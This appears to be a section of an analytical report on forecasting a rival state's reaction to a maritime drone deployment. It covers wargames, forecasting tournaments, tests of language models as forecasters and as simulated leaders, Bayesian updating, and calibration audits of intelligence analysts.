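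### Wargames and red teams

A professional wargame is a kind of role-playing, but it usually has expert players, realistic forces and umpires who decide what each move achieves. It can take months to prepare, so organisers often run it only a few times.

The main strength of a game is that it can turn up options nobody had listed, as when teams in the cyber-weapon experiment gave junior commanders authority to launch. Games also reveal confusion. If the people playing A think a vessel turning away is a concession and the people playing B don't notice it, the planners have found a signal that needs a radio message to accompany it. Such a finding is useful even if it comes from a single game.

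Officials sometimes ignore the results of role-playing exercises. Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) recounts how senior American officers used role-playing to test a plan to bomb North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing would be better overall. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing, which failed. The story is well known because the officers were right, so it is poor evidence of how often such exercises succeed.

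The share of war games that end in escalation is not a reliable estimate of the probability of escalation. Organisers usually start a game in the middle of a crisis, because players would learn little from 90 quiet days. Players may also be readier to act than a president, who would have to live with the result. And if all the games use the same briefing, a mistake in it affects them all.

Suppose A runs five war games that all begin with one of its trackers chasing a submarine across the 50-kilometre line, and the team playing B opens fire in three. That 60% rate applies only if such a pursuit happens, and A's engineers put the chance of that at 2%. Even if the 60% were right, these pursuits would add only 1.2 percentage points to the overall risk that B shoots. The earlier estimate was 0.6 points, so the games could be a reason to double that part of the forecast and leave the rest alone.

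A red team is a group that plays the rival or looks for weaknesses in its own side's plan. Playing the rival looks unpromising, given the results on imagining a rival's view and Kent's experience with the mock Kremlin. Looking for weaknesses doesn't depend on guessing B's thoughts correctly. A red team could notice, for example, that nobody has checked whether B expects A to retaliate, or that the recall drill took place in calm weather. It should have no part in the plan and should report directly to the ministers, because planners can easily bury criticism from their own staff.

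### What the American tournaments found

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), an American intelligence research agency, paid research teams to compete at forecasting world events. Thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won clearly enough that IARPA stopped funding the other teams after two years.

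The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over forecasts, so lower is better. It assigned people to conditions at random, which makes its results easier to interpret than a comparison of volunteers who chose their own method. About an hour of training in base rates and common errors improved scores by roughly 10%, and people who worked in online teams did better than people who worked alone. Each year the organisers put the most accurate 2% or so together in elite teams, and most of them kept doing well, so their earlier success wasn't just luck.

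Green and Armstrong, by contrast, found that working together did not help experts who used analogies. Their experts consulted colleagues however they liked, usually for less than an hour, whereas the tournament teams worked together for months and saw how their forecasts turned out. If A has only two days, a meeting may add little, and the experts should at least write down their own estimates first.

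The project also improved its forecasts by combining them. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the average away from 50%. The last step makes sense when forecasters know different things. If several people each have a separate reason to think an event unlikely, all the reasons together should make it more unlikely than any one person thinks. One formula for the adjustment is:

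*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

*p* is the average forecast, and *a* is a number above 1 that the organisers choose based on what would have worked on past questions. With *a* at 1.5, an average of 30% becomes 22%. In the strait, that would move the forecast chance of a clash from above the ministers' limit to below it. A's analysts should use the average unadjusted, because they mostly read the same reports and have no long record for choosing *a*.

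Over two years and 261 questions in the same tournament, prediction market prices were more accurate than a simple average of people's forecasts. But the teams' forecasts beat the market once the organisers had weighted and adjusted them, and their advantage was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time. A's ministers need early forecasts because they have to decide before the vessels sail.

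The tournament's results may not carry over fully to B's reaction. Most of its questions were about events that didn't depend on what the forecasters' government did, and the organisers could score hundreds of them. A's question is about one secret plan. If A posted the question on a public site, B could read it, and a trader who knew the plan could reveal it through the price. A would need forecasters with security clearance, so it would have fewer people to choose from, probably with less varied knowledge. Governments have tried this, and Britain opened an internal forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020.

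### Two days, two weeks or three months

*With two days*, A should start from the count of past cases and ask at least five experts to list and rate analogies independently, which takes about half an hour per expert. The experts should also give separate probabilities for a clash with and without the vessels. The analysts can take the median of each probability and use the second day to find out why the experts disagree. If the closest analogies mostly ended in force but the count gives only 15%, the analysts should tell the ministers.

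*With two weeks*, A can add simulated interaction. Green estimates that an experienced person needs about a week to write a good description, and that ten role-plays cost about as much as ten hours of experts' time. A needs ten role-plays with the vessels and ten without, which takes 120 people at six players each. They don't all need security clearance if the description moves the dispute to an invented sea and changes the equipment. The disguised version must keep whatever matters to B, above all that the vessels could find its nuclear forces. The results should mainly help A decide which reactions to prepare for, and should change the probabilities only a little.

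*With three months*, A should hold one or two wargames in the first month to look for missing outcomes and confusing signals, and have a red team attack the plan's assumptions. The analysts can then correct the description before running the role-plays. Meanwhile, small teams of trained, cleared forecasters should answer questions about B that will be settled within weeks, such as how it will respond to A's survey voyage. Their scores will show roughly whose forecasts deserve more weight, though a dozen questions can't reliably separate skill from luck. A should begin the voyage in the first month, so that the teams know how B responded before they give the ministers their final numbers.

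## Using language models as forecasters and as stand-ins for the rival

Ten role-plays with the vessels and ten without would take 120 people. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, could play all the parts in an afternoon. A's analysts could also skip the role-play and ask the model for the probability of a clash. These two uses need different evidence. Analysts can score a model's probabilities against what happens, as they would a person's. But when a model plays B, its moves are useful only if B's government would make similar ones, and a model that forecasts well may still play B badly.

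### AI forecasters against people

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of other entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. One of the tournament's questions was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the development of data centres. In February, Metaculus (2026) had reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027.

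The win doesn't prove that AI has already done so. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written in August when an AI system was already leading the contest, calls such results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with an AI forecasting company, so he had some reason to present them as stronger evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench provides a broader comparison. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from databases covering subjects such as share prices and armed conflict. The human standard is superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records like the members of the Good Judgment Project's elite teams. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model at the time a Brier score of 0.101, against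 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The margins of error overlap a lot, so the results fit a tie better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company with a stake in the question because it sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The objection is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Results also depend on the kind of question. On questions from prediction markets, superforecasters still led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 in April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

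Even a good score on those market questions may be less impressive than it looks, because the forecasters see the market's current price. *The Copier Line*, a forum post (Dominus, 2026), examined the forecasters with enough settled market questions to test. By August, 442 of them had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it. A forecaster can therefore do fairly well by staying close to the price, but A will have no market price for B's reaction to a secret plan.

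A also needs conditional forecasts, one with the vessels and one without. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the piece expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions. Until a new test now under way is finished, A has better grounds for trusting a model on whether B will hold its spring exercise than on how B would react to 40 vessels.

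Language models may be most useful for the research behind a forecast. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take its author a week, and describes a system that read election results in Amharic for one question. A's analysts could use such a system to search navy announcements in a dozen languages for uneventful deployments, which people tend to miss. They would have to check every case it found, because language models sometimes invent facts.

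### Forecasting a war as it happened

The contests provide little evidence about wars in particular, but Li and colleagues tested five models on their 42 questions about the 2026 Middle East war. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, and at each one gave the models news articles that 12 outlets had already published. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787. The models then answered each question separately with a probability. Because the war began after their training data ended, they could not recall what had happened.

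Each model's score was 1 minus the average gap between its probabilities and the outcomes, so a model that answered 50% every time would get 0.50. The five models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic effects, averaging 0.79, and reached 0.85 on questions about Qatar's halt to energy production. Economic effects follow fairly regular steps. For example, attacks on tankers lead insurers to cancel their cover, and ships then stay away even if nobody has closed the route.

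The averages were lower, at 0.67 for both questions about the war spreading to new countries or crossing new thresholds and questions about political signals. On 27 February, the day before the American and Israeli strikes, Omani mediators were reporting "significant progress" in talks between Washington and Tehran. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave these reports a lot of weight and raised their estimates of the probability that the United States would put diplomacy or sanctions before force. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same articles but gave that outcome a much lower probability, on the grounds that the military build-up had created its own momentum.

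The models also disagreed about whether Britain would join the attack. Opposition politicians were loudly demanding that it do so, and Gemini gave a much higher probability than Claude and GPT-5.4, which put more weight on the absence of British warships from the Gulf. The models agreed more about NATO, which has formal rules for when it enters a conflict.

The models did worst at one of the three moments chosen on 3 March, when nine countries were already involved and Israel had sent troops into Lebanon. All of them gave high probabilities that the war would spread further. The models averaged 0.55 on the three questions asked at that moment, and Claude scored 0.35, well below what it would have got by answering 50% to every question.

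B's reaction to the vessels will resemble these political questions more than the gas market. B's foreign ministry could hint at a compromise while its navy loads ammunition and a friendly government claims that talks are going well. A model could give the hint too much weight, as GPT-5.4 and Gemini did. But on 28 February, several models did not assume that Iran would respond as mildly as it had in June 2025, a mistake people might easily have made. According to Claude's answer, Iran's leaders had already survived one American attack and had less to fear from another.

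Li and colleagues do not want their study treated as a benchmark. The scores depend partly on how long they waited for each event, which was at least a week, and partly on how each model expresses confidence. A model that says 100% gets more credit for being right than one that says 80% for the same reasons. These effects make the ranking of the five models nearly meaningless. The contrast between economic and political questions is more informative, although all 42 questions concern the same war, so one surprise could have made several answers wrong at once.

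If A's analysts ask a model for a probability, they should describe the cases with and without the vessels in the same words, then change a detail such as the number of vessels. Suppose the model gives an 18% chance of a clash with 40 vessels and 6% with none. If it then gives 22% for 12 vessels, without a plausible explanation of why a smaller fleet would be more provocative, the analysts should put little weight on the original 12-point difference. They also shouldn't treat forecasts from three models as independent, because the models were trained on much of the same text.

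### Models playing both sides of a crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next action. It then announced an action and chose the one it would actually take, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a value of up to 1,000 points but hid the values from the models.

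On average, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149, on a 1,000-point scale with very uneven steps. A formal protest is worth 3 points and a full-scale conventional assault 80, so mistaking one for the other is an error of 77 points, smaller than Claude's average. Near the top, 85 points is less than the gap between two neighbouring nuclear threats. Payne also counts a forecast as exact if it is within 50 points, so a forecast that the rival would recall its ambassador would count as exact if the rival exchanged artillery fire instead. All four outcomes in A's question would fit into the bottom tenth of this scale.

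The models' biases also differed. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points, and about one in nine of its forecasts was at least 200 points too low. Gemini overestimated it by 55 points on average, while Claude had almost no overall bias.

Some of the worst forecasts came near deadlines. Twelve games had a deadline, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these, it acted with restraint for 18 turns. On turn 19, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out threats and forecast a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes, which a random accident built into the game escalated to full nuclear war. In another game, Gemini noted that repeated false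 alarms could hide a real attack, but it still forecast only a threat.

A's analysts could make the same mistake if B has been patient for years. They should ask whether B will at some point lose the chance to get the vessels out, for example when a permanent base for them opens. If so, B's past patience is weaker evidence that it will wait.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving ground, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and the models never chose any of them. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to where they had started, which they did 45 times. Real leaders sometimes give way, as Khrushchev did over Cuba, but the game's rules discouraged concessions. The side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Players in one scenario were also told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". The lack of concessions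 may therefore have as much to do with the game as with the models.

The forecasting errors are weak evidence of how well a model would predict B. Payne's models forecast other language models that had similar instructions and played by the same rules. They also saw what their opponent had announced and done in each of the last five turns. A has no such record for B's president, who may have faced only one or two comparable decisions and has to deal with generals, public opinion and the fear of being killed. In a long game, forecasting that an opponent will repeat its last move might also work fairly well.

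Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. Without that calibration, A's choice of model could determine the result. In a crisis with no deadline, GPT-5.2 would probably make B look passive, while Claude, which regularly escalated to threats against cities, would make B look dangerous. To choose between them, A would have to know which one B resembles, which is most of what it wanted to learn from the simulation.

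### How much the instructions matter

Payne's games were unusually violent, with tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of them. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had models play two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. In a third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

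They ran each version only a few times, so the difference could be partly chance. Unlike in Payne's games, players in the first two versions set their own goals, and players in all three could describe any move instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson say they don't know which of these differences mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the goals and the format of the moves separately.

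The effect of the stated goal is a serious problem for A because A is trying to find out what B's goal is. The simulated B will probably be aggressive if the analysts tell the model that B wants to drive A out of the strait, and cautious if they tell it that B wants to keep its submarines safe without a war. They could run both versions to see how B might act under each assumption, but they would still need other evidence to decide which goal is more likely.

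Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) partly repeated a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In the original, five models, now several generations old, played eight countries over 14 simulated days, and all were prone to sudden escalation. Elbaum and Panter used one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. They scored every action for how escalatory it was, then added fewer than 50 words to the roughly 1,800-word instructions.

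| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| A short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| A request to plan for goals while reducing unwanted reactions | 28% |
| A request to think about ways to de-escalate | 57% |
| Much less randomness in the model's choice of words | 48% |

Elbaum and Panter find this encouraging, since officials who use a model for advice can easily make it more careful. But it is a problem when the model plays B, because one of these changes more than halved the escalation, though none of them added a fact about any of the countries. If A's analysts prefer cautious wording, they could make the simulated B cautious without noticing.

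The choice of model can affect the answer more than the type of crisis does. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked models to rate from 0 to 100 whether they would order an invasion, using 640 short descriptions that varied the odds of victory, public support and other conditions. GPT-4o mini, the main model he tested, gave average ratings of about 30 to 43 across five types of war. When he repeated the experiment with other models, their overall averages ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, so the particular numbers are out of date, but an analyst who had used only one of them would not have known that another might give such a different answer.

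### What to test before a model plays B

Before a model plays B, it should reproduce past decisions by B that are missing from its training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, apparently because the model was repeating history instead of responding to the game. Telling a model to forget what it knows does not reliably work, according to research that Li and colleagues cite. Some forecasting companies rerun old questions using only the news available at the time, but this works only if the model's training also ended before the event.

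A's analysts should therefore test the model on decisions that B made after the model's training ended, or on older ones that never became public. If B only protested in 17 of 20 such reactions to moves by A, a model that always predicts a protest would get 17 right, so the analysts should look mainly at whether the model picks out the other three. They can also change a fact in the scenario that ought to matter. If the model playing B reacts just as strongly after they move B's submarine base to another ocean, it is probably repeating a familiar story about drones and disputed waters.

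Next, the model's behaviour should stay about the same when the analysts reword the description. They could write ten versions with identical facts, changing the order, the tone and whether the model chooses from a list. Some should be in B's language, because League and Dawson point to a study in which models gave answers more favourable to a government when prompted in the language of a country with tight control of the press. If the model uses force in 5% of runs with one version and 35% with another, the analysts can't tell from the simulation whether the risk is above the ministers' limit.

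Running a model more times measures its behaviour more precisely, but doesn't show whether B would behave the same way. If one version of a model used force in 140 out of 1,000 runs, the 95% interval for how often that version uses force would be about 12% to 16%. League and Dawson compare repeated runs to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. Running several models can reveal that they disagree, but not which of them is right.

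The model should also play different leaders differently. Payne's two invented states had a cautious, consultative president and an unpredictable, risk-taking premier, but each model kept its own style whichever side it played. He takes this as a sign that the Cold War character of the roles did not determine the results. It also suggests that giving the model a description of B's president may hardly change how it behaves. *Human vs. Machine*, the 2024 comparison with national security experts, found that models failed to reflect differences between the people they were dealing with, as Payne summarises it. A could test this by having the model play two of B's past naval commanders, one who tended to hold fire and one who didn't, in incidents it has not read about.

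It is also worth comparing a model with human players. In that 2024 study, the models of the time were significantly more aggressive than the experts. League and Dawson want more comparisons of this kind, mainly to find out whether models play like people. A could give a model the same disguised description it gives the role-players and compare how often each chooses force. Agreement would be only mildly reassuring, because A's role-players are not B's officers either and may have read many of the same books about deterrence that the model was trained on.

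These tests must use the same version of the model that will later play B, since a developer's update could change its behaviour. Running a copy on A's own computers would prevent updates and keep the plan secret, but A probably couldn't then use the newest commercial models.

The analysts can still use a model that fails the tests to find possible reactions that nobody has listed. League and Dawson agree with critics that games played only by models reveal more about the models than about how people would fight, but the analysts can check an idea without trusting the model's play. For example, if B strings nets across the narrowest part of the strait in one run, they can find out whether B owns enough nets and whether its navy has ever practised laying them.

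## Turning the evidence into a probability and testing its calibration

A's analysts estimated the chance that B will use force against the vessels at 9.5% from their own reasoning about B and at 15% from a count of past cases. They should start from the 15%, because they chose those cases by fixed rules, and then adjust it for what they learn about B.

Suppose that news of the plan leaks, and in mid-February a satellite photographs B's patrol boats loading live ammunition outside the exercise season. The analysts judge that rivals do this before 60% of uses of force, but also in 20% of cases that end without force. In 100 cases like the strait, the rival would use force in 15, and the warning sign would appear in 9 of those. It would also appear in 17 of the 85 cases without force. Force would therefore follow in 9 of the 26 cases with the sign, so the probability of force given the sign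 is about 35%.

The calculation is faster with odds. The sign is three times as common before the use of force as in other cases, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying odds of 15 to 85 by 3 gives 45 to 85, which is again about 35%. Statisticians call this Bayesian updating. If the photographs had shown nothing unusual, the estimate would have fallen to 6 in 74, or about 8%.

At 35%, the vessels would raise the chance of any clash in the strait by about 33 points, well above the 20 points at which the plan fails by the ministers' own values. The analysts leave the background risk at 5%. Live ammunition might raise that too, which would slightly reduce what the vessels add. A starting probability of 9.5% instead of 15% would give 24% after the warning sign and a rise of 23 points, so the plan would still fail, but narrowly.

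### How uncertain the 35% is

The 35% estimate can't be more reliable than the count behind it. With 3 uses of force in 20 cases, the 95% interval for the base rate ran from 3.2% to about 38%. Applying the same warning sign raises those ends to about 9% and 65%. The ministers' limit, a 20-point rise in the chance of a clash, corresponds to a 21% chance of force against the vessels, which is inside that range.

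The plan would pass if the true base rate were below about 8%. Even at 8%, a set of 20 cases would include three or more uses of force about one time in five, so the analysts can't rule that rate out.

The likelihood ratio is uncertain too, because only 3 of the 20 cases involved force. Suppose the analysts found the sign in 2 of those 3 cases and in 3 of the other 17. Then 2 of the 5 cases with the sign ended in force, or 40%. If they had misread one old report about a patrol boat, and the sign actually came before only 1 of the 3 uses of force, the estimate would drop by 15 points to 25%.

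Ministers who have to choose today should still act on 35%, but the wide range is a reason to look for better evidence if they can wait.

### Comparing a revised plan

The ministers can also change the plan. Suppose A keeps the vessels 100 kilometres from B's base instead of 50 and tells B about them in advance, first privately and then in public. The trackers would hear less at that distance, so the ministers value this version at 0.8 units instead of 1. The analysts put the chance of any clash at 15%, which matches the base rate only by coincidence.

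| Option | Value before harm | Chance of a clash | Rise | Value after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vessels in port | 0 | 5% | 0 points | 0 |
| Original plan | 1 | 38% | 33 points | 1 − 5 × 0.33 = −0.65 |
| Revised plan | 0.8 | 15% | 10 points | 0.8 − 5 × 0.10 = 0.30 |

The revised plan passes at that estimate, even though its lower value gives it a stricter limit of 16 points, equivalent to about a 17% chance of force against the vessels. So the ministers can ask the analysts whether distance and notice would really halve the chance that B uses force, from 35% to about 17%. The 15% estimate assumes a much bigger cut, to between 10% and 11%.

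That assumption needs its own evidence, such as past cases in which a state gave notice and the rival held back. Nobody has counted such cases yet, and officials who worked on the original plan will want the revised one to pass. If the ministers put the harm from a clash at 50 units because of the nuclear risk, the revised plan is worth 0.8 − 50 × 0.10 = −4.2, and the vessels should stay in port.

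### Counting the same evidence twice

A few days after the photographs, B's defence minister declares that B will defend itself against the vessels. Officials have used such words three times as often before their state used force as in other cases. Multiplying the odds by 3 again gives 135 to 85, or 61%.

This is probably too high. The minister may have spoken because of the same decision that put ammunition on the boats, in which case the speech adds little new evidence. The analysts should ask how often such words appear *when the rival has already loaded live ammunition*. If they appear in 90% of those cases when force follows and 75% when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the estimate rises from 35% to 39%.

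Analysts can also count a fact twice by using it to choose the base rate. If they start from the 33% rate for craft near nuclear bases, they have already allowed for B's base and shouldn't raise the estimate again because B has one. Similarly, three newspapers that report the ammunition may all rely on one company's photograph. Analysts can guard against double counting by noting each item's source and possible cause, then looking for items that share either. Reassuring evidence needs the same check, since a calm statement from B's foreign ministry and a calm briefing to A's ambassador may come from one set of instructions.

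### Putting the number into words

Sherman Kent wrote in an essay collected in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994) that "estimating is what you do when you do not know." He learned early how badly words can convey an estimate. In March 1951, the office where he was deputy chief issued an estimate that described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what the phrase meant, and Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

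Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what probability they meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

The American standard for such words is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in its present form in 2015. It ties seven pairs of terms to ranges:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
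| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

These terms would have prevented most of the confusion in 1951, but they are too coarse for A's decision. At 35%, the analysts would write that B is "unlikely" to use force against the vessels. A minister could easily read that as approval of the original plan, which fails at any probability above 21%. The range from 9% to 65% extends from "very unlikely" to "likely". The analysts should give the number alongside the ministers' limit.

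The directive also separates a probability from confidence in it and forbids analysts to put both in one sentence. The probability is about what B will do, and confidence is about how good the evidence is. A's analysts should have low confidence in their 35%. If one more rival shot down a drone, the count would go from 3 in 20 to 4 in 21 and the estimate from 35% to 41%. If they had started from 300 uses of force in 2,000 cases, one more would barely change the estimate.

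Readers can also mistake low confidence for low probability. A minister who hears "35%, with low confidence" may treat the danger as doubtful and therefore small, when the true figure could as easily be 50% as 20%.

### Scoring one forecast

If the original vessels sail after all, A can score the forecast with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The 35% forecast would score:

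(0.35 − 0)² ≈ 0.12 if no force follows

(0.35 − 1)² ≈ 0.42 if it does

Someone who always says 50% always gets 0.25.

Suppose an adviser who likes the plan had said 10%. She scores 0.01 if the 90 days pass quietly and 0.81 if B fires. A quiet outcome would make her look far wiser than the analysts, but it had a 65% chance even if they were exactly right. If the true chance of B is 35%, the analysts' expected score is 0.23 and hers is 0.29. Forecasters have no reason to shade their numbers, because they get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

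Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If rivals use force in 5% of some set of cases, a person who says 5% every time will average 0.0475 without knowing anything about the rivals. That looks much better than the 0.23 the analysts can expect, but the questions are easier. Anyone who quotes a Brier score for reaction estimates should also give the score a forecaster would have got by repeating the base rate.

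### How many forecasts a test needs

Even 20 outcomes are too few to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose A's analysts have given a 10% chance of force in many separate cases, but the true rate is 20%. This error matters because the revised plan is acceptable at a 10% chance of force but not at 20%.

Over 70 forecasts, about 7 uses of force should occur if the analysts are right and about 14 if the true rate is 20%. A reviewer could decide beforehand to call the forecasts too low if force is used 12 or more times. This rule would wrongly fault accurate analysts about 4% of the time and would detect a true rate of 20% about 77% of the time. With only 20 forecasts, the reviewer would have to set the threshold at 5 uses of force to keep the risk of faulting accurate analysts that low. The test would then miss a true rate of 20% nearly two times in three.

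Seventy is also an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that the cases are independent and that the analysts gave a probability of 10% in all of them. If A forecast the reactions to four contested AI deployments a year, collecting 70 cases would take more than 17 years. By then the software, the analysts and probably B's president would have changed, so the result would measure the calibration of an earlier team.

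Researchers can measure much smaller errors with many questions. A forecaster who says 10% when the true probability is 20% worsens their average Brier score by only 0.01. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) report that their test for AI forecasters can detect a difference of 0.004. The test uses 1,417 questions about past events, which the systems answer from a fixed collection of 15 million documents. Any government will have fewer estimates of how rivals react to AI deployments to score.

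### What audits of real forecasters have found

A could ask whether analysts like its own have been well calibrated on other subjects. Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't know how accurate their forecasts are because they don't track them, though Canada is an exception.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by the 15 analysts in the Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts rated the probability of each forecast from 0 to 10 in the internal versions of their reports, and experts from outside the unit later recorded what happened. The mean Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

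To explain the score, Mandel and Barnes split it into three parts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The 0.240 is what the analysts would have scored by giving the base rate for every question. The 0.182 is the credit they earned for discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. The 0.016 is the penalty for imperfect calibration. A forecaster who only repeats the base rate has no calibration penalty but earns no credit for discrimination, so good calibration alone would not make A's analysts useful.

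The penalty came mainly from underconfidence. Events the Canadian analysts called probable happened more often than predicted, and events they called improbable happened less often. The analysts were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policy. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found very good calibration and some underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that gave probabilities in words. It didn't support the suspicion that the analysts did well because their topics were easy.

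The scores leave out about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers because they were too vague for a clear verdict, though including them as partly right or unknown raised the mean score only to 0.090. Conditional forecasts, 15% of the unit's 3,881 judgements, are left out entirely. A forecast of how a rival would respond to a Canadian move would usually be conditional, so the audit provides little or no evidence about estimates like A's. By contrast, one forecast that Mandel and Barnes quote gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months, which an analyst can estimate without asking what Canada will do.

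Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite bias, overconfidence. He collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners who were attending military colleges. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Using words instead of numbers did not help, as statements the officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

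They also tended to say yes. Friedman asked some people whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others whether Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. A could check its own forecasters in the same way, by asking half of them for the chance that B will use force and the other half for the chance that it won't.

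Most of Friedman's questions were about facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. He also asked for some forecasts, including one about a ceasefire in Ukraine, and respondents were even more overconfident in these. None of the questions he quotes is about how a rival would react to a move by the respondent's own government.

Differences in how people worked probably explain much of the gap between the two results. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions, had their drafts reviewed by managers, and had to defend their conclusions to sceptical readers. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions from intuition, and he warns that their answers don't represent careful analysis. But leaders often rely on intuition in a crisis. A minister who says in a meeting that there is "maybe a 10% chance" of trouble is doing much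 the same as those officials.

The two audits imply opposite adjustments to A's forecast. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct the Canadian forecasts with the formula that tournament organisers use to move an average away from 50%, setting *a* at 2.2. That would turn A's 35% into 20%, just inside the ministers' limit for the original plan. Friedman advises officials to move their estimates towards 50%, and to treat something they think unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%. A should make neither adjustment until it has a forecasting record of its own. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction.

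Friedman's warning takes only about two minutes to read, however. He gave a randomly chosen group of officials a short account of how overconfident earlier groups had been. The officials who got it had an average score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't. A's ministers could read something similar before they discuss the vessels.

### Forecasting what would have happened

IARPA, the American agency that ran the forecasting tournaments, later studied a problem closer to A's. Its FOCUS programme tested forecasts about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Earlier research had hardly measured the accuracy of such forecasts, according to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*. Nobody can rerun history, so IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about computer simulations, which researchers can run as often as they like.

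Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. One simulation was the strategy game Civilization V, with the computer playing every side. Forecasters read a long report on a game that the Inca had come to dominate, then had to say how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers knew the answer because they had run the changed game many times. Other questions were about a chess variant, competing species and an invented pandemic.

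Four teams took part. The team of superforecasters finished 0.6 standard deviations above a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. A team recruited through advertisements in Ohio, which alternated between working alone and in groups, finished 0.37 standard deviations above the students. The third team did about as well as the students. The organisers had published no results when Quartz reported these figures, so they are provisional.

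FOCUS questions have the same form as A's comparison between sending the vessels and keeping them in port. But no forecaster was predicting a rival's response to a move by their own government, and the "rivals" in the game were programs that follow fixed rules. Forecasters could also run 50 practice games to get a base rate, while A can't rehearse the deployment. The results support using people with good forecasting records, but they don't show how often such people would be right about B.

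Taken together, the audits cover tens of thousands of judgements and contain almost nothing on the question A's ministers are asking.

### Deployments that never happen

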